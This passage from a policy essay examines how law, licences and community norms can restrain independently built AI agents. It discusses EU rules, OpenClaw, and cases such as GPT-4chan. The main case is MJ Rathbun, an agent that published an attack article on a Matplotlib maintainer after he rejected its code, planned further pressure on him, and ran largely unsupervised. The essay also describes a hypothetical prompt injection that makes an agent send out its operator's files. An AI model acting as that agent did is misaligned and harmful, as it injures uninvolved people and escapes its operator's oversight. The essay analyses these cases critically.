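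The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Someone might have a claim if their agent deleted their family photographs, but not if it emptied their work inbox. The directive does not list damage to reputation, so it would probably not have helped Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked in an article.

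### A hobbyist, a foundation and a company

Suppose a hobbyist in Lisbon publishes Errand, an agent that emails strangers on its operator's behalf, free of charge under an open-source licence. A non-profit foundation later takes over its maintenance. A company in Munich adds a simpler interface and sells the result to small businesses and households, who install it on their own computers. All three want people in the EU to use Errand.

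| Duty | Hobbyist | Foundation | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the agent secure | None under the Cyber Resilience Act | Must have a cybersecurity policy from December 2027 | Must meet the full security requirements from December 2027 |
| Reporting exploited vulnerabilities | Voluntary | Required from December 2027, if it helps develop the code | Required since September 2026 |
| Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act | None | None | Possible |
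| Compensation under the new directive | None | None while its activity is non-commercial | Liable for defects, including those in the free code |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

The last row is uncertain for the hobbyist and the foundation because the AI Act's duties depend on who places a system on the market or puts it into service. Someone who only publishes code that others install may have done neither.

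Suppose attackers discover that a hidden instruction on a web page can make Errand send them its operator's files. If the company learns of the attacks at 9 a.m. on Monday, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must also inform affected customers, report the vulnerability to the foundation and, where appropriate, share any fix it has written. The foundation can then release that fix to everyone, so the seller's duty can also protect people who use the free version.

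Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers the hobbyist depends more on money than on how dangerous Errand is. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026. Under that guidance, an individual who offers both free and paid versions is covered only for the paid one. A donation link doesn't make a project commercial, even if donations exceed its costs. However, the regulation's introduction lists donations above costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. The guidance is not legally binding, so a court could take a stricter view.

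If a second hobbyist forked Errand, removed its approval step and gave the result away, they would also have no duties under the regulation. A company that made the same change and sold the result would count as a manufacturer if the change affected the product's security or altered its purpose. But a company might avoid much of the regulation by running Errand on its own servers and selling access to it. Orrick notes that the regulation usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely without the user installing anything.

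### Warnings and orders in China

Chinese authorities have mostly addressed the organisations that use OpenClaw. In February 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that badly configured copies could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. It advised organisations to check whether their copies were reachable from the public internet and to tighten access controls, but did not ban the software. In March the authorities reportedly told government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

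Official attitudes were mixed. At about the same time, Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies for people and companies building on OpenClaw. China's central authorities seem to have been more worried about agents on sensitive networks than about agents in general.

In February, the Dutch data protection authority similarly warned organisations against using experimental agents such as OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data. An order to a bank works because the bank can discipline its staff and control what they install at work, but it does not affect what employees run on their own laptops at home.

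### Publishing code and running a service

A US law against publishing agent code would face a constitutional obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer source code, reasoning that programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor, had wanted to post encryption programs online, but export rules required him to get a licence first.

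But courts give the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that a program for removing copy protection from DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order forbidding the magazine publisher Eric Corley from posting it. The government can restrict code this way if it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to. A ban on all agent frameworks would probably fail that test, but a narrow ban on distributing a tool whose main purpose is to break into computers would have a better chance.

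The First Amendment restrains the government, so it does not stop GitHub from removing a repository or a model company from closing an account. This makes relying on suppliers attractive, but it also calls for caution, because a government that could not ban some code directly might press companies to remove it instead.

The prosecution of Roman Storm tests how far a developer can be criminally responsible for what other people do with software. Storm helped create Tornado Cash, which mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily trace who paid whom. Criminals, including North Korean hackers, used it to launder stolen money. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions evasion charges.

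Prosecutors want to retry Storm on the two undecided charges, and he has asked the judge to acquit him. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported in August that Judge Katherine Polk Failla had set the retrial for 26 April 2027 but had not yet ruled on his request. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, says his existing conviction carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. He had not yet been sentenced when it wrote.

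The same group has warned that the conviction would give the government "unlimited power" to prosecute developers whose code others misuse, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. This seems overstated. Prosecutors argued that Storm and his partners ran a business, maintained a website that made the service easy to use, and profited from it while knowing that criminals used it. A hobbyist who publishes an agent and has no further involvement is in a very different position, but someone who hosts the agent for strangers, charges them and ignores evidence of fraud is in a position much closer to Storm's.

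The worry about how far prosecutors will go is more reasonable. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reported that at a hearing in April 2026 a prosecutor seemed to imply that ordinary users might be liable if their money had mixed with criminal funds. Another court had already rejected part of the government's approach to Tornado Cash in November 2024, when, as Crypto Valley Journal recounts, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the service's unchangeable programs because they were not anyone's property. The Treasury lifted its sanctions in March 2025. In February 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to protect developers from criminal prosecution.

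Together, these cases make it hard to punish someone merely for publishing a general-purpose agent, but easier to punish someone who runs a service with it. European law makes broadly the same distinction between giving code away and doing business with it.

### Large firms and exempt builders

One objection to these duties is that only large companies can afford them. Suppose security tests and paperwork cost €50,000 a year. That is half the income of a company that takes in €100,000, but only 0.05% of the income of one that takes in €100 million. If small companies stop offering agents, customers will have fewer to choose from, and the remaining companies will have more power over how agents work.

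The Cyber Resilience Act eases the burden on small companies a little. Authorities cannot fine micro or small enterprises for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, and they must consider a company's size when setting other fines. A company can also reuse one risk assessment for a family of similar products, as Orrick explains. But small companies still have to meet the main security requirements. Nobody yet knows how many will leave the market, because most of those requirements do not apply until December 2027.

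The problem would be more acute with duties on model companies, because many of them sell their own agents. A company required to block dangerous agents could use safety as an excuse to block its competitors. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the company to publish its rules, apply them to its own agents and let builders appeal to someone independent. These requirements would add still more work, which the largest companies could handle most easily.

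The other main objection is that the law exempts the builders who are hardest to reach through professional norms. Neither ChaosGPT's anonymous maker nor the hobbyist in Lisbon sold anything. The European Union deliberately protected non-commercial open-source work because it contributes to research and innovation, and it also exempted people who contribute code to somebody else's project. A volunteer who had to document risks and support an agent for five years might reasonably decide not to publish it.

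Supporters of supplier duties can argue that these duties make it unnecessary to regulate volunteers, because a model company could refuse to run a dangerous agent whether a business or a hobbyist built it. But current European law does not generally require companies to refuse, and no supplier can block an agent that a hobbyist runs with a capable enough model on their own computer. To address agents run this way, lawmakers would have to regulate the release of open-weight models or hold individuals responsible for what they build and run.

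## The case that independent builders should be left free

It might be wrong to restrict the agents that hobbyists run on their own computers, even if a law or a norm could do so. Defenders of independent builders argue that people have a right to run whatever software they like, and that restricting hobbyists would leave a few companies in control of agents. They add that outsiders can check public code for faults, and that it is better for an agent to fail in a hobbyist's home than in a bank.

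### Freedom 0

The argument from rights comes from the free-software movement. Its founder, Richard Stallman, holds that users deserve four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose (Freedom 0), to study and change it, to share copies, and to share changed versions. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), he argues that licence conditions limiting Freedom 0 would achieve little and "could wreck the free software community".

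He compares software to a pen, which someone could use to write an order to torture a dissident. Even so, he tells the pen's maker, "you must not have the power to control people's activities through their pens". By the same reasoning, someone who writes an agent framework has no right to decide what a stranger does with it.

Stallman also objects to restrictions on practical grounds. People disagree about ethics, so if developers wrote their views into licences, users would face a huge variety of rules. He imagines a program that people may use to process any vegetable except spinach. A single task can involve hundreds of software components, and the user would have to check the licence of each one. If a task needs 300 components, and each independently has a 1% chance of carrying a licence that forbids the task, the chance that the user may go ahead is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

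But Freedom 0 limits only what developers may demand in a licence. It doesn't exempt anyone from the law, and Stallman points out that a person who commits fraud with free software is still guilty of fraud. He also says that developers have no obligation to write features that lend themselves to uses they disapprove of. They don't have to publish anything, either. In another essay, the GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, he writes that choosing not to distribute a program mistreats nobody.

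A builder can therefore accept Freedom 0 fully and still follow a norm of restraint. If OpenClaw's maintainers removed the feature that wakes the agent every half hour, users would still have all four freedoms, because anyone could add it back. Other builders could think less of anyone who did, without taking away that person's right to do it. Freedom 0 is a strong argument against a licence that forbids full autonomy, but a much weaker one against a professional norm of not building it.

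### Licences that restrict use

Some developers want more control than Freedom 0 allows. The essay *I don't want my software to kill people* argues that authors who give their work away should have the right to restrict its use. The Ethical Source movement, whose leading figures include the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke, promotes licences that restrict use. According to Stack Overflow, some bar companies that illegally overwork their developers, and others forbid uses that violate human rights. Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, put similar restrictions on models and sometimes on code.

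These restrictions usually rely on copyright. People generally need permission to copy or change somebody else's software. A restrictive licence gives them permission on condition that they avoid listed uses and, often, that they impose the same limits on anyone they pass the software to. If they break the condition, they can lose permission, and the copyright holder can sue. Stallman doubts that courts would enforce all such conditions, because he thinks they stretch what copyright law permits.

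One common RAIL clause applies directly to agents because it forbids using the software to interact autonomously with a person "unless disclosure and consent is given prior to interaction". In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) studied a website where developers can generate a RAIL from 25 clauses, and this is one of the ten mandatory ones. Nearly half of the 308 licences that people generated covered source code, so a builder could apply the clause to an agent framework as well as to a model.

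Suppose the hobbyist in Lisbon had published Errand, the imaginary agent that emails strangers, under such a licence. Before Errand interacted with a stranger, its operator would have to make sure that the stranger knew it was a machine and had agreed to hear from it. The first email is an interaction, so on a strict reading Errand could never write to a stranger uninvited. The clause demands more than the EU's AI Act, which requires disclosure but not consent.

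The Open Source Initiative doesn't accept licences that restrict use, such as Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), as open source. Its definition forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, so a licence can't prohibit a particular use. A licence also can't require users to get the developer's approval for risky uses, because users must be able to meet any condition without consulting an outside authority. A developer may still publish code under a RAIL, but should not call it open source.

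Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes an April 2026 statement in which the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, called RAILs nonfree and unethical. The foundation objected that RAILs don't require developers to release their training data or source code, so a company could use one and still keep power over its users. It concluded that "we should oppose licenses that restrict how software can be used". The objection about data and code is a good reason to distrust the word "responsible" in a licence's name, but a developer could release both and still forbid some uses.

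Many developers ignore this advice. McDuff and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAILs covered 12.1% of models and conventional open-source licences covered 61.5%. (These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5% of all the models would exceed the number with a licence.) Ethical Source licences for ordinary software are less popular, and The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'*, part of a handbook for researchers, calls their adoption "relatively limited".

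The study also found that different RAILs often restrict the same things in similar words, which partly answers Stallman's worry about spinach. If all 300 components in the earlier example had the same clause, the user would need to check only one rule and would have a 99% chance of being allowed to proceed.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, describe the tools for tracking whether people obey them as "severely lacking". A scan can find restricted code in a project, but it may not show what the operator does with it. Small teams often can't afford to investigate, and the 2025 study still described the clauses as untested in court. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell wondered whether one such licence was meant more to express ethical concern than to pursue unethical users.

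Ehmke told Stack Overflow that companies and their lawyers "care very much about what a license says", which is a good reason to expect licence restrictions to have some effect on companies. But an anonymous hobbyist has no legal department to raise objections, and can often find a substitute with fewer restrictions. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, restricted how people could use its V3 model but then released its R1 model under the permissive MIT licence.

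### Keeping agents out of a few hands

The OpenClaw Foundation's main argument is that people should have power over their own AI. When OpenClaw announced the foundation, it complained that AI today feels "locked in someone else's cloud, answering to someone else's interests", and said that people should be able to own their AI just as they carry their own laptop. When Peter Steinberger joined OpenAI, he said he wanted OpenClaw to remain a place for "people that want a way to own their data".

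A personal agent may read its owner's mail, calendar and files, and act in the owner's name. If only three companies could offer one, they could raise the price, choose which jobs it would do, or make it favour their own services when it booked a hotel. A customer who left might lose years of the agent's memory. An OpenClaw operator keeps that memory in text files on their own disk and can switch to another company's model by changing a setting.

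How much a norm of restraint would concentrate power depends on who follows it. If the laboratories and the hobbyists both gave up fully autonomous agents, nobody would have them. The danger is that the laboratories would persuade everyone else to stop and then carry on themselves. Independent builders have good reason to suspect this, because the laboratories sell agents and would benefit from losing free competitors. The risk of concentrated power is a strong argument against one-sided restraint, but a much weaker one against human approval, isolation and disclosure, which hobbyists can adopt easily while keeping their agents.

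OpenClaw also offers less independence than the foundation suggests. An operator who rents a model still sends their data to the supplier and must follow its rules. Being able to leave the supplier gives them bargaining power, but they are fully independent only if they run an open-weight model on their own hardware. That option also frees reckless operators from the supplier's rules. Spreading agents among thousands of people keeps a few companies from controlling them, but it worsens the unilateralist's curse because more people could misjudge a risk.

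### Faults in the code and harm from its use

Public code helps people find faults. In Widder and colleagues' interview study of a deepfake project, one participant recalled that somebody had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a rival closed-source app, secretly using other people's computers to earn money. The miner would have been harder to hide in code that anyone could read, and an open project's records would have shown who added it.

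Widder and colleagues distinguish harm that better code can fix from harm that comes from how people use a program. If a bug let OpenClaw accept commands from a sender its operator had never approved, any competent programmer could find the bug and propose a repair. If an operator told the agent to send abuse to strangers, the code would be working as designed, and the public record of who wrote each line wouldn't show the abuse. Widder and colleagues argue that openness helps a lot with the first kind of harm but can make the second more common, because abusive users get a working program without having to build one.

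Reading the code of an agent such as OpenClaw shows which tools the model can use, but not which one it will call, because that depends on the model's trained parameters and the text it receives. When the agent MJ Rathbun published an article attacking the Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, readers of the public code could not tell whether the operator had told it to.

In the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *Episode 4*, Widder suggests that developers can leave their code open and still build restrictions into it, even though a programmer could remove them. He calls such a restriction "a speed bump" because it would stop some people who can't program, and says that preventing even 10% of harmful uses would matter to the people spared. Such restrictions are consistent with Freedom 0, since Stallman leaves developers free to decide what their programs do. But they may work less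 well for agents than for deepfake tools, because an operator who can't program can ask a coding agent to remove them.

### Learning from small failures

Zvi Mowshowitz wanted people to build agents while models were weak, so that society would be prepared for powerful ones. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar argument about OpenClaw. According to *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), he thought it was good that hobbyists were trying the software first, and he expected their experience to teach people a lot before any large company adopted it.

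He gave the example of an agent with access to both a restaurant's booking page and a calendar full of personal information. A hobbyist whose agent leaks a dinner date discovers a problem that a hospital would otherwise discover through a far more harmful leak.

This is a reasonable prediction, but institutions did not wait long for the lessons. Goldman published the interview on 12 February 2026. In mid-March NVIDIA launched NemoClaw, its version of OpenClaw with a secure environment, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that every company needed an OpenClaw strategy. By July, according to OpenClaw, industrial companies including Siemens were building engineering agents on NemoClaw. The secure environment suggests NVIDIA took the security problems seriously, but a month is very little time to study how a new technology fails.

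People also learn little from a failure if the person responsible keeps quiet. While MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, other builders could not examine the instructions and settings behind the attack on Shambaugh. A disclosure norm would have made the incident more useful to everybody, including those who want builders left free.

The more serious objection is that somebody else's experiment harmed Shambaugh, who had never agreed to take part. Ben Seri, a security executive whom Goldman also interviewed, advised ordinary users to treat OpenClaw as if they were in a chemistry lab with a highly explosive material. Even this fairly permissive advice implies isolation, because a sensible chemist would keep bystanders out of the room.

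### Publishing, running and releasing

People who say that builders should be free may mean free to publish code, to run it on their own machines, or to release an agent among people who did not consent. An argument for publishing can easily be mistaken for an argument for all three.

The case for leaving builders free is strongest when it comes to publishing code. When the hobbyist in Lisbon posts Errand's code, other people can read, criticise and repair it, and use it without depending on a large company. American courts treat source code as speech. Each person who downloads Errand also decides separately whether to run it. Still, the author can't recall the code, and it may reach thousands of people who could never have written it. A tool designed mainly for breaking into computers is therefore much harder to defend than a general-purpose agent.

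Running Errand is also easy to defend if the use is really private. Suppose an operator tests it on a spare laptop by having it email five imaginary customers whose inboxes all belong to the operator. If Errand deletes a file, only the operator loses it. In the GNU Project essay, Stallman says that writing a program and using it privately "does no wrong to others", and this test fits his description.

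But an agent's access matters more than where it runs. If the operator connects Errand to their real inbox and uses a model rented from a company, what a friend told them in confidence may end up on that company's servers without the friend's agreement. The argument for the freedom to run an agent at home is therefore most persuasive when the operator isolates the agent.

Suppose the operator gives Errand the addresses of 10,000 strangers. If each spends 30 seconds on its email, Errand takes up about 83 hours of other people's time in one night. Freedom 0 limits what developers may demand of users, but it doesn't entitle users to anyone else's time or reputation. The recipients can't inspect Errand's settings or switch it off. An operator who had to label the emails and approve them before they were sent would still own the agent, the data and the code, so the worry about concentrated power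 barely applies.

People write to strangers without permission every day, so a lack of consent can't by itself make an agent's message wrong. One polite, clearly labelled email does little harm, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The case for restraint is stronger when an agent contacts more people, could do more damage to each of them, or is harder for them to stop.

This is a problem for the strongest version of the norm. The Hugging Face researchers who oppose fully autonomous agents want people not to develop them at all, which restricts builders during development, when their claim to freedom is strongest. Rules about approval and disclosure mostly apply once an agent starts to affect other people, so a builder who rejects the ban could still accept them. The best reason to intervene earlier is the possibility of catastrophe. If a single copy of an agent could do enormous damage,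 a rule about releasing it would come too late once thousands of people had the code.

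## Whether community disapproval changes what builders do

If a rule about releasing agents would come too late, people who want restraint have to influence builders earlier, and most of them can do so only by objecting. There seems to be no experiment on how agent builders respond to objections. Other evidence includes an interview study of a controversial open-source project, two public scandals, and the written AI policies of a few hundred projects.

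### The deepfake developers

Deepfake software replaces one person's face with another's in a video. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. They interviewed eleven members of an open-source project that makes such software, which they picked because its leaders had taken an unusually public stand on ethics.

The project's leaders say the software is for ethical uses only. Anyone who even discussed pornographic content on the project's chat server faced an immediate ban. More than 500 users were often online at once across the project's chat and forum, asking for help or giving it. The interviewees, all men, included developers, moderators and users, and had a median of seven years' programming experience.

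Many people in the project thought they could do little about misuse. Its copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License, lets people use the code for any purpose. One leader lamented that he couldn't control what people did with the software, although he had helped choose the licence. A moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project".

Others argued that misuse was inevitable. An anonymous Reddit user had already released the original face-swapping algorithm, and rival programs were easy to find. One leader thought people had probably used the software to try to influence an election, but said they would otherwise have used another app. Some interviewees saw the software as a neutral tool. One compared the project to the makers of paint and canvas, whom nobody blames for an offensive picture.

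These arguments can weaken a builder's own scruples (g in the deterrence condition). Someone who believes that others will release the same program anyway has less reason to feel responsible for releasing it. The claim that no norm can bind everyone may therefore be partly self-fulfilling.

But the leaders did more than these arguments suggest. They refused to help anyone make pornography, and they banned people who asked. One said refusing support was the best they could do, but admitted that people who wanted to make pornography would not mention it. Another sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash logs, but said he tried not to read those details because he wanted the logs for improving the software. He had evidence of breaches and chose not to act on it, so a community's chance of detecting a breach, p, depends on both what its volunteers can see and what they are willing to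 look at.

The leaders also discussed technical restrictions, such as a filter for pornographic images. One leader expected users to move to a fork that had neither the filter nor the community's moderators. Another thought a restriction would stop a lot of people, because those who wanted pornography mostly had little interest in how the software worked. The leaders decided against restrictions, so neither prediction was tested.

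At least some of the project's good conduct followed outside pressure. After the media associated the project with non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub put its page behind a login, and Discord banned some members. One leader said the project's public statements on ethics were a response to these events. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login requirement. The leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornography site and apparently faced no such restrictions.

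This sequence suggests that the threat of losing users influenced the leaders more than disapproval alone did. But their motives were mixed. Several interviewees cared about consent, and one tested his work by asking whether he would show it to his mother. Professionals who made deepfakes for clients resented the link with pornography, and one interviewee said the bad reputation was largely why the community was hostile to people who asked for help making pornography. Disapproval had more influence on people who hoped to earn money or respect from the technology.

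Widder and colleagues' eleven interviews can show how some developers justify their choices and which sanctions they say they use, but not how common those views are. The project's leaders helped write the recruitment message, and the volunteers may have been the most conscientious developers or the most eager to defend the project. The researchers also watched discussions on the chat server and GitHub, but they warn that self-reports are a limited guide to behaviour.

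Most importantly, the researchers did not measure misuse. They write that the leaders' efforts have "clear effects", but their evidence is that users thought the developers were doing all they could. That shows users approved of the policy, but not that anyone made less pornography.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, caused a scandal in June 2022 that tested the effect of disapproval more directly. He took GPT-J, an open-weight language model, and trained it further on more than three years of posts from "Politically Incorrect", a 4chan message board notorious for racist abuse. He then used bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, to post on the board more than 30,000 times without disclosing that they were bots. Kilcher made a video about the experiment and uploaded the model to Hugging Face for anyone to download.

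GPT-4chan imitated forum posts and did not pursue goals, so it barely counts as an agent. But its bots posted unattended and hid that they were bots, which would breach the human-approval and disclosure norms.

Kilcher, who had a doctorate and had co-founded a company, published under his own name, so he was certain to be identified. The people who objected were his professional peers. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a researcher in medical AI, said that the experiment would never have passed a research ethics board. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a public statement condemning the deployment, and more than 300 people signed it. The signatories conceded that the AI community had no agreed norms on releasing models. Kilcher described the episode as a prank.

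Disapproval seems to have influenced Hugging Face more than it influenced him. Within days the company switched off the tool that let visitors try the model in a browser, and then blocked downloads. By then people had reportedly downloaded it more than a thousand times. Copies continued to circulate through file-sharing networks, and a popular program for running models at home later linked to them in its instructions. The block probably kept out some casual users, but anyone who could follow short instructions could still get the model.

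Kilcher also appears to have suffered little lasting harm. In 2023 he helped lead OpenAssistant, a large volunteer effort to build an open chat model, and NeurIPS accepted a paper about it. The work was useful, and a past stunt would have been a poor reason to reject it. He may have lost invitations or job offers that outsiders never heard about. Still, if condemnation by several hundred colleagues left a named researcher's career largely intact, it is unlikely to deter a hobbyist who has no research career.

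It is harder to tell whether the condemnation deterred anyone else, because a person who reads it and drops a similar plan leaves no record. But ten months later the maker of ChaosGPT did much the same thing, releasing an outrageous bot and a YouTube video, this time anonymously. The scandal over GPT-4chan had not removed the audience for such stunts, and may have shown others that it existed.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

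In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, whose operator nobody could identify, submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib through the GitHub account "crabby-rathbun". Scott Shambaugh refused the code.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and had spent longer writing it up for a new programmer than coding it would have taken. The maintainers later decided the change was too fragile to be worth making, so they would not have merged it no matter who wrote it.

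The refusal kept the code out, but it did not make the agent back down. After publishing its attack on Shambaugh, the agent posted a follow-up, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), listing its next steps. These included watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down", perhaps appealing to other maintainers, and documenting incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights". The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

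The agent also offered code to SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Contributors there recognised the account within about a day and warned others on the project's mailing list. This is the kind of gossip Ellickson found among ranchers, and it spread quickly between two projects with no common management. But it worked because the agent was still using the same name.

The technology news site Ars Technica breached its own standards when it covered the incident, publishing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. After he complained, the site admitted what had happened, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists its retraction of the article. Shambaugh could hold the site to its standards because he knew whom to complain to and its editors cared about readers' trust, but he had no such leverage over the agent's operator.

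### The operator's account

The operator came forward about six days after the attack but stayed anonymous. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post about it. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and claimed to have supervised it using messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to reply without asking.

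Outsiders can check only some of the story.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent published the attack after Shambaugh closed its proposal | Public records on GitHub and the agent's blog |
| The agent ran on OpenClaw | The operator's word, and clues in the agent's profile |
| It ran in a sandbox and had its own accounts | The operator's word |
| The operator switched between several companies' models, so no company saw everything the agent did | The operator's word |
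| The operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication | The operator's word, though the speed and style of the posts fit |
| The operator published the agent's real SOUL.md | A matching but incomplete copy in the agent's own post, which the operator could have arranged |
| After complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" | The operator's word, and comments by the agent that guidance came only after the attack |

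Fairly strong clues pointed to OpenClaw. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, noted that the profile had a row of crustacean emoji, which OpenClaw's users had adopted as their symbol.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval. The proposal, the attack and the apology all appeared within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent researched and wrote posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could. The operator's own post had spelling mistakes and a different style from the agent's. Shambaugh estimated a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, since the operator could send messages throughout and nobody can verify the published account. He estimated a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

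These are the victim's careful guesses, based only on public traces, but they go against his interest in having someone to blame. If he is right, disapproval had to reach a person who was barely paying attention before it could change anything.

The personality file gives some reason to doubt that a builder can write good behaviour into an agent. It contained instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech, but also one "real rule", not to be "an asshole". If the file is genuine, the agent acted against a written norm. Shambaugh found in it none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get round a model's safety training.

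The operator also says that the agent ran in a sandbox, which would satisfy the norm of isolation. The sandbox protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent needed only a GitHub account and a blog to attack him. Builders may find isolation easy to accept because it protects them, so their compliance is little evidence of whether they would accept a rule that protects strangers.

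### What stopped the agent

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to leave the account up as a public record. The account was inactive by the day before he published his post about the operator. The operator presumably switched the agent off, though there is no direct evidence. GitHub does not appear to have stopped the agent, and Matplotlib's maintainers could not have done so.

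This is some evidence that disapproval can influence an anonymous person. The operator had little to fear, yet came forward, published the agent's instructions and apologised. The apology was half-hearted, however. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator as apologising if the experiment had "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in watching the experiment to stop it. If so, the public outrage, which might have shamed someone else into stopping, gave the operator a reason to continue. In the deterrence condition, the outrage would have raised both the gain from running the agent and the sanction for it.

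Shambaugh could have punished the operator further by publishing the clues he had found to their location and background, but he kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. His decision shows a non-technical limit on informal punishment. Exposing an anonymous operator could bring far more abuse than the offence deserves, or direct it at the wrong person, so the people most committed to good conduct may refuse to do it. The operator therefore remains free to start another agent under a new name.

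### Projects' rules on AI contributions

Shambaugh could refuse the agent's code without arguing about principle because Matplotlib already had a written rule. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares that rule with those of five other organisations. They include LLVM, which makes tools for building compilers; OpenInfra, which supports software for running data centres; and the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation, which each support many projects.

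Each policy received a score from 0 to 5 on each of six subjects. A score of 0 means the policy ignores the subject, 3 means it has a mandatory rule that does not mention autonomous agents, and 5 means the rule covers agents and includes a way to check or enforce it.

| Organisation | Disclosure | Responsibility | Human oversight | Licensing | Enforcement | Reviewers' workload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
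| LLVM | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Matplotlib | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| OpenInfra | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| SymPy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Apache | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The totals combine largely unrelated subjects. Apache and the Linux Foundation focus mainly on copyright, and a project can have excellent copyright rules without restricting what agents do. Without the licensing column, LLVM would have 18 points, Matplotlib 17, OpenInfra 14, SymPy 11, Apache 6 and the Linux Foundation 3.

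Of the six projects, only LLVM and Matplotlib explicitly forbid autonomous agents from contributing. LLVM also expects contributors to be able to answer reviewers' questions about their work, so someone who merely passed on a model's output may get caught. Only Matplotlib backs its rule with stated penalties, warning that it may ban irresponsible users or report them to GitHub.

SymPy developer Oscar Benjamin raised the problem of poor AI-generated contributions on the project's mailing list in October 2025. The project adopted a policy early in 2026, a few weeks before MJ Rathbun arrived. The policy assumed that a person was using the AI and would answer for the result. After the incident, a contributor pointed out that no human would be accountable for an agent's contribution.

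The next day, Manita proposed an amendment to restrict autonomous agents. SymPy closed the proposal in March without adopting it, and the issue he had opened was still unresolved on 7 May. He therefore had a stake in the policy that he and Amari later scored, and they acknowledge that independent researchers should repeat the scoring before anyone relies on it.

The missing clause made no visible difference. SymPy's contributors flagged and rejected the agent's code, as Matplotlib's had, because they agreed on what the policy was for. A written rule can save a maintainer an argument. The shared understanding was enough here, but it might not be against an agent whose operator disputes the rules or hides that it is an agent.

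There is also evidence that these norms spread between projects and become stricter without a regulator requiring it. In June 2023 Apache recommended that contributors label AI-generated work with the phrase "Generated-by". OpenInfra later adopted the label, made it compulsory and added a second one for work that AI had only assisted.

The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, took a different approach to low-quality AI-generated reports. It had been paying people who reported security flaws. Manita and Amari say that submissions rose to about eight times the normal rate while the share that proved genuine fell from more than 15% to zero. In February 2026 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty programme. This removed the reward for everyone, including honest researchers, so he did not need to identify or shame anybody.

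### What the rules protect

A larger study, *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), looked at the reasons given in the AI policies of 209 open-source projects. Robles and German first classified the policies with a language model, then checked every case by hand. Forty-two of the projects prohibited AI contributions.

Each of those 42 projects could give several reasons. Thirty-four cited the burden on maintainers, 33 cited code quality, and 24 cited copyright. Eight objected on ethical grounds, such as the treatment of the workers who label training data or models' energy use, and only three cited security as a primary concern.

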